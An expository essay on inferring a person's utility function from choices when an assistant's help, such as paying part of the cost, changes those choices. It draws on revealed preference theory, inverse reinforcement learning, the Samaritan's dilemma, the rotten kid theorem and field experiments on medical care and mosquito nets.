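# Inferring a person's utility function from choices that the observer's help changes

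## Utility functions, choices and the problem that help creates

Since the 1930s, economists have used a person's choices as evidence of what that person values, and researchers who build robots and software assistants now do the same. The assistant observes a person's choices, estimates how much that person values each outcome, and acts on the estimate. The estimation methods come from settings where the observer only watches. But an assistant also helps, and a person who expects help may choose differently.

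Suppose a shop sells two bottles of wine, one at $60 and one at $15, and a person chooses the $60 bottle while an assistant stands ready to pay. If the person expected to pay, an observer can conclude that they value the expensive bottle at least $45 more than the cheap one. If they expected the assistant to cover the whole bill, the price difference didn't affect the choice, so the observer learns only that they like the expensive bottle at least as much as the cheap one. The observer can't tell whether the difference is worth 50 cents or $100 to them.

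What a choice shows depends on what the person believed when they reached for the bottle. Someone who expected to pay, and then found the assistant's card already on the counter, has still shown that the $60 bottle is worth the extra $45 to them. Someone who expected a treat hasn't shown this, even if they then had to pay. An assistant that mistakes the second person for the first may keep buying $60 bottles, perhaps from the person's own account, for someone who would never have spent the money. The assistant needed to know the unaided choice, the one the person would have made without an assistant. That may well have been the $15 bottle, but nobody observed it.

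### Ranking options and measuring strength of preference

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person can compare any two options and the comparisons are transitive, so that someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. When only the order of the numbers matters, any other numbers in the same order work equally well, so averages of them are meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

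An assistant that has to trade one thing against another, such as a better bottle against $45, needs more than a ranking of the options. It needs numbers whose gaps measure strength of preference. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured these gaps using lotteries. For example, suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and asked what chance of Cardiff would make it exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If the answer is 3/4, and the person values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both scales describe the same person, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary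 and the proportions between the gaps are unchanged.

### From choices back to utility

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists do without the inner scale and define preference by choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far. They kept the inference, called revealed preference, that a person who chose x when y was available at known costs values x, net of cost, at least as much as y.

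Beliefs complicate even this modest step. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. The wine case works the same way, except that the belief is about who will pay.

With several choices on record, an observer can also check whether they are consistent. Suppose wine costs $20 a bottle and cheese $10 a piece, and a shopper spends $70 on three bottles and one cheese when one bottle and three cheeses would have cost $50. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $70 on one bottle and three cheeses when the earlier basket would have cost $50. Each week the shopper could have bought the other basket and had $20 left. If more is always better, no utility function can fit both choices, because it would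 have to rank each basket above the other. Economists call the rule against such loops, of any length, the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

It is easy to see that a person who maximises utility obeys the rule. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which a journal published in 1967, established the less obvious converse. If a finite record of purchases contains no such loop, some utility function explains every purchase in it, and a well-behaved one at that: continuous, increasing, and concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, describe the absence of loops as the only consequence that utility maximisation has for such data. To run the check, the observer looks for a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase,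 such that for every pair of purchases s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t · p_t · (x_s − x_t),

where x is the basket and p the list of prices. The number λ_t is the worth of an extra dollar at purchase t. In words: if another basket in the record would have been better than the chosen one, it must also have cost enough more to explain why the person did without it. These are linear inequalities, and a computer solves them easily.

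Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the theorem's condition that more is better, a constant utility function would fit every record, because a person who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. Even when a record passes, many different utility functions can fit the same finite data, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes checks of this kind for language models.

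The check also depends on using the prices the shopper expected to pay. Suppose that in the first week, the shopper who seemed to contradict themselves expected an assistant to cover three quarters of the cost of the wine. A bottle would then cost them $5, so the basket they chose would come to $25 and the one they passed over to $35. They didn't turn down a cheaper basket that week, so their choices no longer contradict each other. An observer who used the shelf prices would have wrongly judged them irrational.

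### Utility in dollars, mistakes and sequences of actions

Purchases yield a measure of strength of preference if the observer assumes that utility comes in units of money. Under quasilinear utility, a person's total is v(x), the dollar value of the thing chosen, plus whatever money remains. Choosing x over y then implies

v(x) − v(y) ≥ p(x) − p(y),

which is where the $45 in the wine case came from (the right-hand side changes when somebody else pays, as the next section works out).

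The assumption amounts to giving λ the same value at every purchase, so that a dollar matters equally to the person however many they have left. An observer can test this. Write Afriat's inequality for two purchases in both directions, set λ to 1 and add the two lines. The utilities cancel, leaving

(p_t − p_s) · (x_t − x_s) ≤ 0,

so the amounts bought cannot, on balance, rise with the prices. Someone who buys one bottle a week at $10 and then, after a pay rise, two a week at $20 fails this test while passing Afriat's. Dziewulski and colleagues trace the full condition, for records of any length, to work by Browning in 1989 and by Brown and Calsamiglia in 2007. For a bottle of wine the assumption seems harmless. For a car or an operation it is much harder to defend.

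People also make mistakes, and the same person facing the same two bottles will not always take the same one. *Time will tell* (2018) recalls an experiment on risky choices that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951. Their subjects did not always take the option with the higher estimated utility, but they took it more often the further ahead it was. Noisy-rational choice builds that pattern into a formula:

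P(x) = exp(β·u(x)) / Σ exp(β·u(y)),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer, x included. The number β measures how closely choices follow utility. At zero the person picks at random, and at very high values they almost always take the best option. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses a version that economists call the Luce rule to model AI agents that choose on a person's behalf.

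With two options, the odds of x against y are exp(β·(u(x) − u(y))). If utility is measured in dollars, net of price, and β is 0.1 per dollar, an option with a $10 advantage is chosen about 73% of the time, and one with a $30 advantage about 95%. Repeated choices can therefore carry information about strength of preference that a single choice lacks. But this inference depends on the formula, because a different assumption about the person's mistakes would imply different utility differences from the same frequencies. The observer also needs some known quantity, such as a price difference, to fix the units, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

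Inverse reinforcement learning extends this reasoning from single choices to sequences of actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 definition of the task, which is to "determine the reward function being optimized" from measurements of an actor's behaviour over time. A reward function scores each step, and the actor aims for the highest total. The algorithm looks for a reward function under which the observed path scores higher than the alternatives. Many functions usually qualify, and some early methods chose among them with a rule of thumb, taking the one that put the observed behaviour ahead by the widest margin. Others started from a prior probability for each reward function and combined it with a model of noisy-rational choice.

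*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which likens inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preference, gives a reason to infer a person's rewards even though copying their habits would be simpler. To predict how investors would respond to a new tax on their trades, an analyst has to know what the investors want, not just how they trade untaxed. An assistant has the same problem whenever its help changes the person's situation.

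### The consistent set and identification

The consistent set contains all utility functions that could have produced the observed choices, under the assumed model of how the person chooses. For choices between pairs, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives the requirement in its simplest form, which is that a preference must rank each chosen option at least as high as the rejected one. After the person buys the $60 bottle once with their own money, the set contains every function in which that bottle is worth at least $45 more to them than the cheap one. If the price gap later widens to $60 and the person takes the cheap bottle, the difference in value must lie between $45 and $60. Under a noisy-rational model, every utility function gives every choice some probability, so the observer weights the functions by how likely they make the observed choices instead of ruling any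 out.

If the assumed model is wrong, the set of utility functions it allows can exclude the true one. Suppose the difference between the bottles is worth $5 to the person, who expected the assistant to pay for everything. An observer who assumes that the person was paying will infer a difference of at least $45, which rules out the true utility function. Watching the person make a hundred more choices on the same terms will not restore it to the set.

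Identification concerns what would remain after unlimited data of a given kind: one utility function, or still a set of them. *Preference Identification* (2018) treats the data as a sequence of choice experiments that grows without end, and considers the preferences that fit at every stage. Choices between the two bottles at every possible price gap would fix the difference in their value to the dollar. They would never fix the level, since adding $1,000 to the value of both bottles changes no choice. They would also leave open the value of anything the person never had the chance to choose. De Font-Reaulx, for instance, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. (A later section takes up the formal limits.)

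### The assumption that the person acts alone

In their ordinary form, all of these methods assume that the person would act the same way if unobserved and unhelped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human behaves optimally "in isolation as if no robot exists". They prove that this is not always the best way to behave in an assistance game, where the person and the assistant share the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

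An audience often changes what a person chooses, even without an assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in the fruit basket out of politeness but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. She likes apples just as much in both cases, but an observer who knew nothing about manners would think her choices were inconsistent.

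Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) study an extreme case of this in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*. In their example, Alice reads political blogs, knows that someone is watching, and would rather that person did not learn her politics. They assume that she always prefers to reveal less, and that her ranking of the blogs stays the same whatever the observer learns. Even so, they find that any choices she makes are compatible with any ranking she might have. The observer cannot avoid this by designing the menus she chooses from. Her choices become informative again only under a more specific assumption, for example that she subtracts a fixed penalty for each comparison she reveals.

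This result is a worst case because it allows a concern for privacy strong enough to override everything else. Most people don't care that much about privacy when choosing wine, and someone with a helpful assistant will often want it to understand them. But the difficulty remains even then, because the observer still needs a model of what the person wants it to believe.

An assistant's help breaks the assumption in three ways. It changes the cost the person considers, because they weigh only the part they expect to bear. It also gives the person a reason to signal. If the assistant will act on what it infers, the person may choose an option partly to influence that inference. Finally, help can change what the person knows or wants. For example, the assistant's advice may correct a belief about the wine, or the person may come to like better wine after drinking it for a month.

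## What a choice shows when the assistant pays

Payment is the simplest of the three effects to work out, because it changes only the price. Suppose a person expects the assistant to cover a share ŝ of whatever they buy. This share is the expected subsidy. An item with a shelf price of p then costs them (1 − ŝ)p, which is their co-payment. With quasilinear utility, where v(x) is the dollar value of x to the person, they take x over y only if x is worth at least as much to them after the co-payment:

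v(x) − (1 − ŝ)p(x) ≥ v(y) − (1 − ŝ)p(y).

Moving the prices to one side gives

v(x) − v(y) ≥ (1 − ŝ)(p(x) − p(y)).

A person who takes the $60 bottle in the wine shop shows a difference in value of at least $45 if they expect to pay, $22.50 if they expect the assistant to pay half, and $4.50 if they expect it to pay nine tenths. If they expect it to pay everything, this minimum is zero, so the choice shows only which bottle they prefer, not by how much. Even if they chose for free between every pair of bottles in the shop, the assistant would learn their complete ranking but not what any bottle was worth to them in dollars.

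The subsidy can also be random. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant will pay the whole bill expects to pay half of it on average, and under quasilinear utility behaves as if ŝ were one half.

A subsidy weakens the evidence from an expensive choice but strengthens the evidence from a cheap one. A person who takes the $15 bottle with their own money shows only that the $60 bottle is worth at most $45 more to them. If someone else is paying, the same choice shows that the $60 bottle isn't worth any more to them. An observer who is unsure of ŝ should therefore assume the highest plausible subsidy when the person took the more expensive option, and the lowest when they took the cheaper one.

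An observer also cannot work out ŝ by watching the same person at many different prices. Someone who values the difference between the bottles at $30 and expects help with half the bill will switch to the cheap bottle once the price gap passes $60. So will someone who values the difference at $60 and pays the whole bill. In general, the person switches when the price gap passes (v(x) − v(y)) / (1 − ŝ), so an observer who overlooks the help overestimates strength of preference by a factor of 1/(1 − ŝ).

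The person's mistakes don't show how much they value the difference between two bottles either. When both bottles are free, there is no price difference to set the units of a noisy-rational model. A person who takes the better bottle nine times in ten might value the difference at $22, with β at 0.1 per dollar, or at $2.20, with β at 1 per dollar.

### Help that takes other forms

The inequality assumes that the assistant covers the same share of every price. If it doesn't, the observer should put the difference between the two expected co-payments on the right-hand side, which can change the result considerably. With a $10 voucher good for either bottle, the person pays $5 or $50, and the gap is still $45. The voucher may affect whether they buy wine at all, but their choice of bottle is as informative as before. If the assistant pays only for wine, the choice may not even reveal which option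 the person prefers. Someone who values $2 worth of apples just a dollar more than a bottle of wine will take the free wine, because the apples would still cost them $2.

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, concludes that a gift earmarked for one good is worth as much to the recipient as cash, as long as they still spend some of their own money on that good, because they can cut that spending. In Becker's example, the good takes a fifth of the recipient's income, and a 1% rise in income raises their demand for it by 2%. Each earmarked dollar then leads them to spend 60 cents less of their own money on the good. Becker cites a study of higher education in which private spending fell by at least 75 cents for every dollar of public spending in 1966–67.

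If an assistant pays for the first two bottles of wine each month and the person buys four, they bought the third and fourth at full price, so those two purchases show the same thing they would have shown without help. But Becker also points out that recipients who expect the giver to cut back when they spend will put off spending. A person who thinks the assistant may buy the wine tomorrow has a reason not to buy it today, so not buying it is weak evidence that they didn't want it.

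### Apples or wine

How much an observer loses depends on what the person takes, as a constructed example shows. Apples cost $2 and wine costs $12, and the person takes the apples, the wine or nothing. Beforehand, the observer knows only that each is worth between $0 and $20 to the person. The possible pairs of values form a square, with the value of the apples, a, along the bottom and the value of the wine, w, up the side. The square's area is 20 × 20 = 400.

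Suppose first that the person pays and takes the wine. The wine must be worth at least its price, so w ≥ 12, and its value minus its price must be at least that of the apples, so w ≥ a + 10. Where a is below 2, the first condition is stricter and leaves a strip 2 wide and 8 high, with an area of 16. From a = 2 to a = 10, the second condition is stricter and leaves a right triangle with two sides of 8 and an area of 32. The total area is 48, or 12% of the square. If both goods are free, the only condition is w ≥ a, which leaves half the square.

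Suppose the person pays and takes the apples. The apples must be worth at least $2, which leaves an area of 18 × 20 = 360. The wine's value minus its price must also be no greater than the apples' value minus theirs, which removes the triangle of 32. That leaves 328, or 82% of the square. If both goods are free, taking the apples leaves the other half of the square. The table also covers a half subsidy and an observer who has no idea what subsidy the person expected.

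| Expected subsidy | Pairs left if the person takes wine | If they take apples | If they take nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Half | 28% | 70.5% | 1.5% |
| Full | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Unknown | 50% | 85% | 6% |

In the last row the observer has to keep every pair that fits the choice under at least one possible subsidy. For wine this gives the same 50% as full payment, since anyone who would take the wine at some fraction of its price would also take it free. For apples the figure is higher than any other in the column. Someone who values the apples at $1 and the wine at $5 would buy neither at full price and would take the wine if both were free. But if they expect the assistant to cover 55% of the bill, the apples cost them 90 cents and the wine $5.40, so they take the apples. People like this add a triangle of area 12 to the 328, which makes 340, or 85%.

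A known subsidy changes the comparison that the choice reveals. At full price, the person shows whether the wine is worth $10 more to them than the apples. When both are free, they show whether it is worth more at all. If all pairs are equally likely, the free choice narrows the set more on average. It leaves 50% of the pairs whichever way it goes, while the choice at full price leaves about 69% on average, because the person usually takes the apples and the observer learns little. Not knowing the subsidy never helps narrow the set, since it can only add pairs to those that a known subsidy would leave.

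The assistant often needs to know what the person would buy with their own money. Of the people who take the free wine in this example, only 24% would have bought wine, while 65% would have bought apples and 11% would have bought nothing. An assistant that treats the free bottle as a purchase keeps 12% of the square when it should keep 50%, and it keeps the part where wine is worth most.

Some AI systems already make errors in this direction, though not necessarily for this reason. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models act as travel assistants and choose between options for a user. The researchers then used a statistical model of noisy choice to estimate how much money the choices implied each feature was worth. The language models tended to overestimate what people would pay, especially when expensive options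 were involved.

### When the estimate decides the payment

So far the subsidy has been fixed. But an assistant that pays for what it believes the person values will base the subsidy on its estimate of those values. That estimate comes from choices that depend on the subsidy, so the subsidy and the estimate have to be worked out together.

Suppose the person can get some item only through the assistant. The price is $10, and asking for the item is as much trouble to the person as losing $2. The item's value to them, v, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $16. The assistant can't see v, but it wants the purchase to go ahead if v is more than $10, no matter who pays.

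At first the assistant charges people for every purchase. They ask only if v is at least 12, so the average value among requests is $14. The assistant sees that requested items are worth $4 more than they cost on average, and decides to pay for all of them. Now anyone with v of at least 2 will ask. The average value among requests falls to $9, and the assistant loses an average of $1 on each one. Its estimate was accurate for the people who asked before, but they now make up only 29% of requests.

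If the assistant reacts by refusing everyone, nobody has a reason to ask. If it then remembers the $14 and starts paying again, the low-value requests return. An assistant that keeps re-estimating from the last round of requests can alternate between refusing and paying indefinitely, each time applying a rule that was right for its previous policy.

There is a stable outcome in between. Suppose the assistant pays with probability q and otherwise refuses. Asking is worthwhile for the person if qv ≥ 2, so the people who ask have values from 2/q up to 16, and their average is (2/q + 16)/2. The assistant will be willing to pay some of the time and refuse the rest only if this average equals the price. Setting it to 10 gives 2/q = 4, so q = 1/2. The assistant pays half the time, everyone with v of at least 4 asks, and neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. (The assistant could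 also refuse everything while nobody asks. But this holds up only if it would treat a surprise request as a sign of low value, which is odd when the people with the highest values have the most to gain by trying.)

In the stable outcome, the assistant interprets requests correctly but does little good. Averaged over everyone, including those who don't ask, the assistant spends $3.75 and the person comes out $2.25 ahead. When the person paid, they came out 50 cents ahead and the assistant spent nothing, so the assistant's $3.75 makes the person $1.75 better off. A co-payment of $2 would produce exactly the same requests without any need for refusals.

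The assumption that only the assistant can buy the item favors the assistant. If the person could buy it after a refusal with no further trouble, anyone who valued it above $10 would do so. The assistant's payment would then make a difference only to people who value the item at less than its price.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Economists have studied a closely related problem for half a century. Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted in 2025) considers givers whose willingness to help encourages the behaviour they want to end. In one of his examples, which the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) recounts, a teacher hands back exams and one student complains. Raising that student's grade is the easy response, but it brings more complaints.

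In *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Sescon presents Buchanan's main version of the dilemma as a game. The giver decides whether to help, and the recipient decides how much to work. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the giver's rank is listed first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Giver helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Giver does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

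The giver is better off helping whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this and works less. If the giver could convincingly threaten to withhold help, the recipient would prefer to work, since a payoff of 2 is better than 1. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the giver, so the recipient has little reason to believe it. In Buchanan's other version, which he called passive, the giver wants to help only someone who isn't working. That game has two stable outcomes: the recipient works and gets no help, or doesn't work and gets help.

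The request example shares the basic mechanism, in that expecting help leads people to make requests the assistant would rather not have. But the causes differ, since Buchanan's giver faces the problem despite seeing exactly what the recipient is doing, while the assistant faces it because it can't see v. If it could, it would pay for anyone with v of at least 10 and refuse the rest, and there would be no circularity.

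Buchanan's remedy was for givers to accept the discomfort of refusing. According to ProMarket, an online economics publication, he called this strategic courage and thought that people who compare only short-term costs and benefits had lost it. He also assumed that givers get no satisfaction from the act of giving, because a giver who did might be content to keep helping someone who made no effort. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* explicitly adds altruism to his model and finds that more altruistic givers are less likely to hold firm. This is a problem for anyone designing an assistant, because the weight it gives to the person's immediate benefit also makes its refusals hard to believe.

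Sescon describes two more practical remedies. The giver can publicly commit to rules in advance, or can hand the decision to an agent instructed to follow them. Sescon also argues that the dilemma arises only if help replaces the recipient's own effort. In one of his examples, a farming household that receives more food than it lacks cuts its work from four hours to two. A household with spare land that receives a small tractor and some training raises its work to eight. In data on Philippine households, he finds that gifts and remittances are generally associated with shorter working hours, but with longer hours among people who already work long hours. Relatives may also send more money to people who have lost work, so these figures don't show how much of the pattern the gifts caused.

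### Who moves first

Committing in advance amounts to moving first. In *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, Dijkstra (2007) models one altruist and any number of selfish people, and asks when the altruist can get the outcome they would choose if they controlled everybody's actions. An altruist who moves first can do so exactly when each selfish person's action, at the margin, affects only that person's own payoff. This condition holds in Dijkstra's version of the dilemma because how hard the recipient works doesn't directly affect the giver. Once the gift is fixed, the recipient has an incentive to work the right amount, whereas a recipient who moves first can work less, look needier and collect more.

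When the assistant pays, whether the condition holds depends on whether the amount is fixed in advance. Suppose the assistant gives the person $60 before they enter the shop and lets them keep the change. The person then bears the full $45 difference in price between the bottles, and their choice doesn't affect how much the assistant pays, so the condition holds. If the person's utility is quasilinear, they choose as they would have alone. Now suppose the assistant instead promises in advance to pay half of any bill. This is just as much a commitment, but the condition fails because the person's choice still affects how much the assistant pays.

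### When the person bears the assistant's costs

There is another way to restore the full price difference. The payment distorts the choice because part of the price falls on somebody whose money the person doesn't count. Suppose they do count it, and treat each dollar the assistant spends as a loss of κ dollars to themselves. The inequality becomes

v(x) − v(y) ≥ (1 − ŝ + κŝ)(p(x) − p(y)).

If κ is 1, the subsidy cancels out and the full price difference counts again, as with a couple who share a bank account and don't care which of them pays. In the request example, if the $10 comes from shared money, the person asks only when v is at least 12. The assistant can then say yes every time without knowing ŝ, and the average value among requests stays at $14.

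The same reasoning applies to losses other than money. Becker imagines a husband who cares about his wife and likes to read in bed at night. He reads only if doing so matters more to him than the sleep she loses. Someone watching him read could conclude that he values it quite highly, but couldn't conclude the same about a man who was indifferent to his wife's sleep.

In an assistance game, the person already counts in full any cost that the shared reward includes, so the payment distortion doesn't arise, though the person may still make strategic choices to inform the assistant. The distortion returns when the assistant has costs outside that reward, such as when an employer funds it or a flat subscription covers unlimited requests. Like ŝ, κ depends on the person's own view, so spouses who don't think of the joint account as theirs will spend from it as though it belonged to someone else.

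### Rotten kids

More surprisingly, Becker claimed that even an entirely selfish person may act as if the family's money were shared. He called this the rotten kid theorem, a name he credited to the Barro family. Suppose the head of a family cares about every member and gives money to all of them, and a selfish child can raise the family's total income by giving up some of their own. Becker argued that the child will do so, because the head will then adjust the gifts so that everyone gains.

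For example, suppose a parent earns $70 and a child earns $30, and the parent always evens out their incomes, so each ends up with $50. The child could do something that lowers their own income to $20 and raises the parent's to $90. The total would rise from $100 to $110, and the parent would give the child $35 instead of $20. The child would end up with $55, which is $5 more than before, despite earning $10 less.

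Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, gives a short proof for the case where everyone cares only about money. The head of the family decides how to divide the money, and the division depends only on the family's total income. If each member's share rises with the total, a selfish child who looks ahead will want the total to be as large as possible. The order of moves matters because a parent who has already given everything away can't adjust the shares afterward. According to Dijkstra, Becker did not discuss the order, and Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1977, with King Lear as his example, that the child has to act before the parent gives.

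This would be useful to an assistant, because a person usually chooses first and the assistant pays afterwards. In the wine example, suppose a parent and child have $200 between them. The parent wants the two of them to be equally well off, and counts the child's enjoyment of the wine in dollars. If the child values the $60 bottle at $100 and the $15 bottle at $40, the expensive bottle leaves $140 in cash and $100 of enjoyment, or $120 each. The cheap bottle leaves $185 and $40, or $112.50 each, so a selfish child takes the expensive one. If the expensive bottle were worth only $70 to the child, it would leave them with $105 each, and the child would take the cheap one. The child switches when the expensive bottle is worth exactly $45 more than the cheap one, so even a selfish child whose parent pays for everything reveals whether the better wine is worth the full price difference.

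This works only if the parent is giving enough. In the example, the child ends up with the $60 bottle and $20 in cash. If that bottle were worth $150 to the child, the parent would need to take $5 back, which a giver can't do. An assistant whose only other help is worth a few dollars a month has very little to withhold from someone who has just chosen a bottle that costs $45 more.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions about what people want. Bergstrom remarks that it fails in models that make only "slight concessions toward realism". If a child cares about leisure as well as money, and enjoys money more when there is time to spend it, the child may take too much leisure to draw larger gifts. The theorem can also fail when family members choose between spending now and later, and when the family faces an all-or-nothing decision such as whether to move.

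In the 1989 paper *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom had already worked out which utility functions make the theorem true. Each child's utility must have the form A(a)·x + B(a), where x is the child's spending and a stands for everything the family members do. B can differ from child to child, but A must be the same for all of them. So an action may make a dollar more or less enjoyable, as long as it does so equally for everyone. Otherwise a child could act so that a dollar from the parent added more to their own utility than to a sibling's. Dijkstra finds more generally that an altruist who moves last gets their preferred outcome exactly when selfish people can't affect how much the altruist must give up to raise the selfish people's payoffs.

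Quasilinear utility is the special case in which A is always 1 and B is the dollar value of the thing chosen, which is why the wine example works. The theorem is therefore most doubtful for choices where quasilinear utility is hardest to defend, such as buying a car or having an operation.

Later papers have tried to relax the condition. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) lets children manipulate the price to some extent, and shows that they will still act in the head's interest if the head is sufficiently willing to trade one child's utility for another's. In *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection* (1999), Cornes and Silva proposed a different extension, for families whose members contribute to something they all share. In a comment on that paper, Chiappori and Werning show that the extension fails except in special cases, such as when the children are identical,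 because the conditions for each child's best choice otherwise contradict one another.

An assistant that is still learning what the person values faces a more basic obstacle. The parent in the wine example could even things out only by knowing how much the child enjoyed each bottle. Suppose instead that the parent ignores the wine and splits the remaining cash equally. The expensive bottle then costs the child $22.50 in cash, half the difference in price, so choosing it shows only that the extra enjoyment is worth at least $22.50 to the child. To recover the full $45, the parent would already need to know v, which is what the assistant is trying to learn. The parent could try to judge the child's enjoyment from the choice and reduce the cash to match, but then the child would do better to seem unimpressed by the wine.

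## How far people change their choices when helped

To measure how far help changes people's choices, experimenters usually give it out at random. People who get more help then have the same tastes, on average, as those who get less, so a large difference in their choices must come from the help. Economists have run such experiments on medical care, mosquito nets and water disinfectant. Roboticists and computer scientists have run smaller ones, with people who steer a partly automatic robot or listen to a music player that learns from them.

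### Medical care

The largest of these experiments is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which ran in the United States from 1974 to 1981. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2013) reanalysed its data in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*. The original investigators insured more than 5,800 people from about 2,000 households, at a cost of roughly $295 million in 2011 dollars. They randomly assigned each family to one of six plans for three to five years. On four of the plans, the family paid 95%, 50%, 25% or none of every medical bill. The other two charged different shares for different kinds of care. Free care corresponds to an expected subsidy of 1, and the 95% plan to an expected subsidy of 0.05, which is close to no help.

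The best-known result is that medical spending has a price elasticity of −0.2, meaning that when the price people pay out of pocket rises by 1%, their total spending on care falls by about 0.2%. If this held for large changes too, people who paid 25% of each bill would use about 31% more care than people who paid 95%. An observer who mistook the first group's choices for unaided ones would overestimate the care they would buy for themselves by about 31%. The observer would still be right about most treatments, which people would have had anyway, and wrong only about those they had because somebody else was paying.

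That calculation stretches the estimate too far. It doesn't work for free care, since a constant elasticity of −0.2 predicts unlimited spending at a price of zero. Aron-Dine and colleagues also warn against summarising the experiment with a single elasticity, because most families did not face a single price. Each plan capped a family's yearly payments at 5%, 10% or 15% of its income, and never more than $1,000 in the dollars of the time. About a third of the people with a cap reached it during the year, and after that their care was free.

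The caps matter for inference because people can predict that they will reach them. Suppose someone on the 95% plan has a $1,000 cap and knows in January that they will need an expensive operation in June. They will pay $1,000 that year whatever else they do. A $100 visit to the doctor in January costs them $95 on the day but adds nothing to their total for the year. An observer who knew the plan's terms but not about the operation would conclude that the visit was worth at least $95 to them, when it might have been worth $5.

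Patients also have a reason to move care into a year when they expect to reach the cap. Lin and Sacks (2016), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Health Care Demand*, found in the RAND data that reaching the cap raised people's use of care by more than being on the free plan did. This fits with people hurrying to use free care that they know will soon end. Their choices during those months overstate how much care they would want if it were always free.

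Random assignment can still leave bias if people choose whether to take part after they learn which plan they drew. A family that expects to be ill has more reason to take part if it draws the free plan than if it draws the 95% plan. Aron-Dine and colleagues point out that this could make generous insurance appear to raise spending more than it does. The same problem would affect a comparison between people who use an assistant and people who don't, since those who want the most help are the most likely to sign up.

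### Bed nets at four prices

In the RAND experiment, people chose among thousands of treatments. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, studied a single item, an insecticide-treated mosquito net that protects against malaria. They worked with 20 rural clinics in western Kenya that provide prenatal care. Four served as a comparison group, and the researchers randomly set the price at which each of the other 16 offered the nets to pregnant women. Even the highest price, 40 Kenyan shillings (about $0.60), was a tenth of what a net cost.

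| Price of a net | Share of cost subsidised | Clinics | Women who took one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100% | 5 | 99% |
| 10 shillings ($0.15) | 97.5% | 5 | 92% |
| 20 shillings ($0.30) | 95% | 3 | 82% |
| 40 shillings ($0.60) | 90% | 3 | 41% |

An observer at the free clinics who assumed that women paid the full cost would conclude that nearly all of them valued a net at $6 or more. But the clinics that charged 40 shillings ($0.60) show that more than half of these women would not have paid that price. At those clinics, the same mistake would lead the observer to infer that each buyer valued a net at $6 or more, when her purchase shows only that she valued it at $0.60 or more. The inferred minimum is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − ŝ), from the payment inequality, which equals ten with a 90% subsidy.

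Cohen and Dupas doubt that the observer could conclude that women who turned down a net at 40 shillings didn't much want one. Malaria is common in the region all year round, and they cite an estimate that a pregnant woman there may receive as many as 230 infective bites over 40 weeks. They visited 226 women at home, three to ten weeks after the women got their nets. About 62% said they were using the net, and the visitors saw 57% of the nets hanging. Women who had paid were not clearly more likely to use their nets than women who had got them free. If most of the women at the free clinics had seen little value in a net, more of those nets should have gone unused.

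This evidence is imprecise because few women bought nets at the higher prices, which left few buyers to visit. Among women who owned a net, the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point fall in use to a 12-point rise for each extra 10 shillings. Women who weren't using their nets most often said they were waiting for the baby to be born or for an old net to wear out, so a woman may have valued a net she wasn't using.

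Cohen and Dupas suspect that many women didn't have the cash. Women on their first visit to the clinic were more sensitive to the price than women who had been before. The returning women may have heard about the nets on their first visit and brought money to the second. An extra dollar is worth a great deal to someone with almost no cash on hand, so an observer who assumed quasilinear utility would mistake a shortage of cash for a lack of interest in the net.

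### Separating who buys from what paying does

If people who pay more for a product use it more, there are two possible reasons. A high price may put off people who wouldn't have used the product, which economists call a screening effect. Or paying a high price may itself lead people to use the product so that the money doesn't feel wasted, which is called a sunk-cost effect. An assistant that pays for things needs to know which effect is present, because under screening a person's willingness to pay is evidence of what they value, while under a sunk-cost effect the assistant's own payment would change how the person later behaves.

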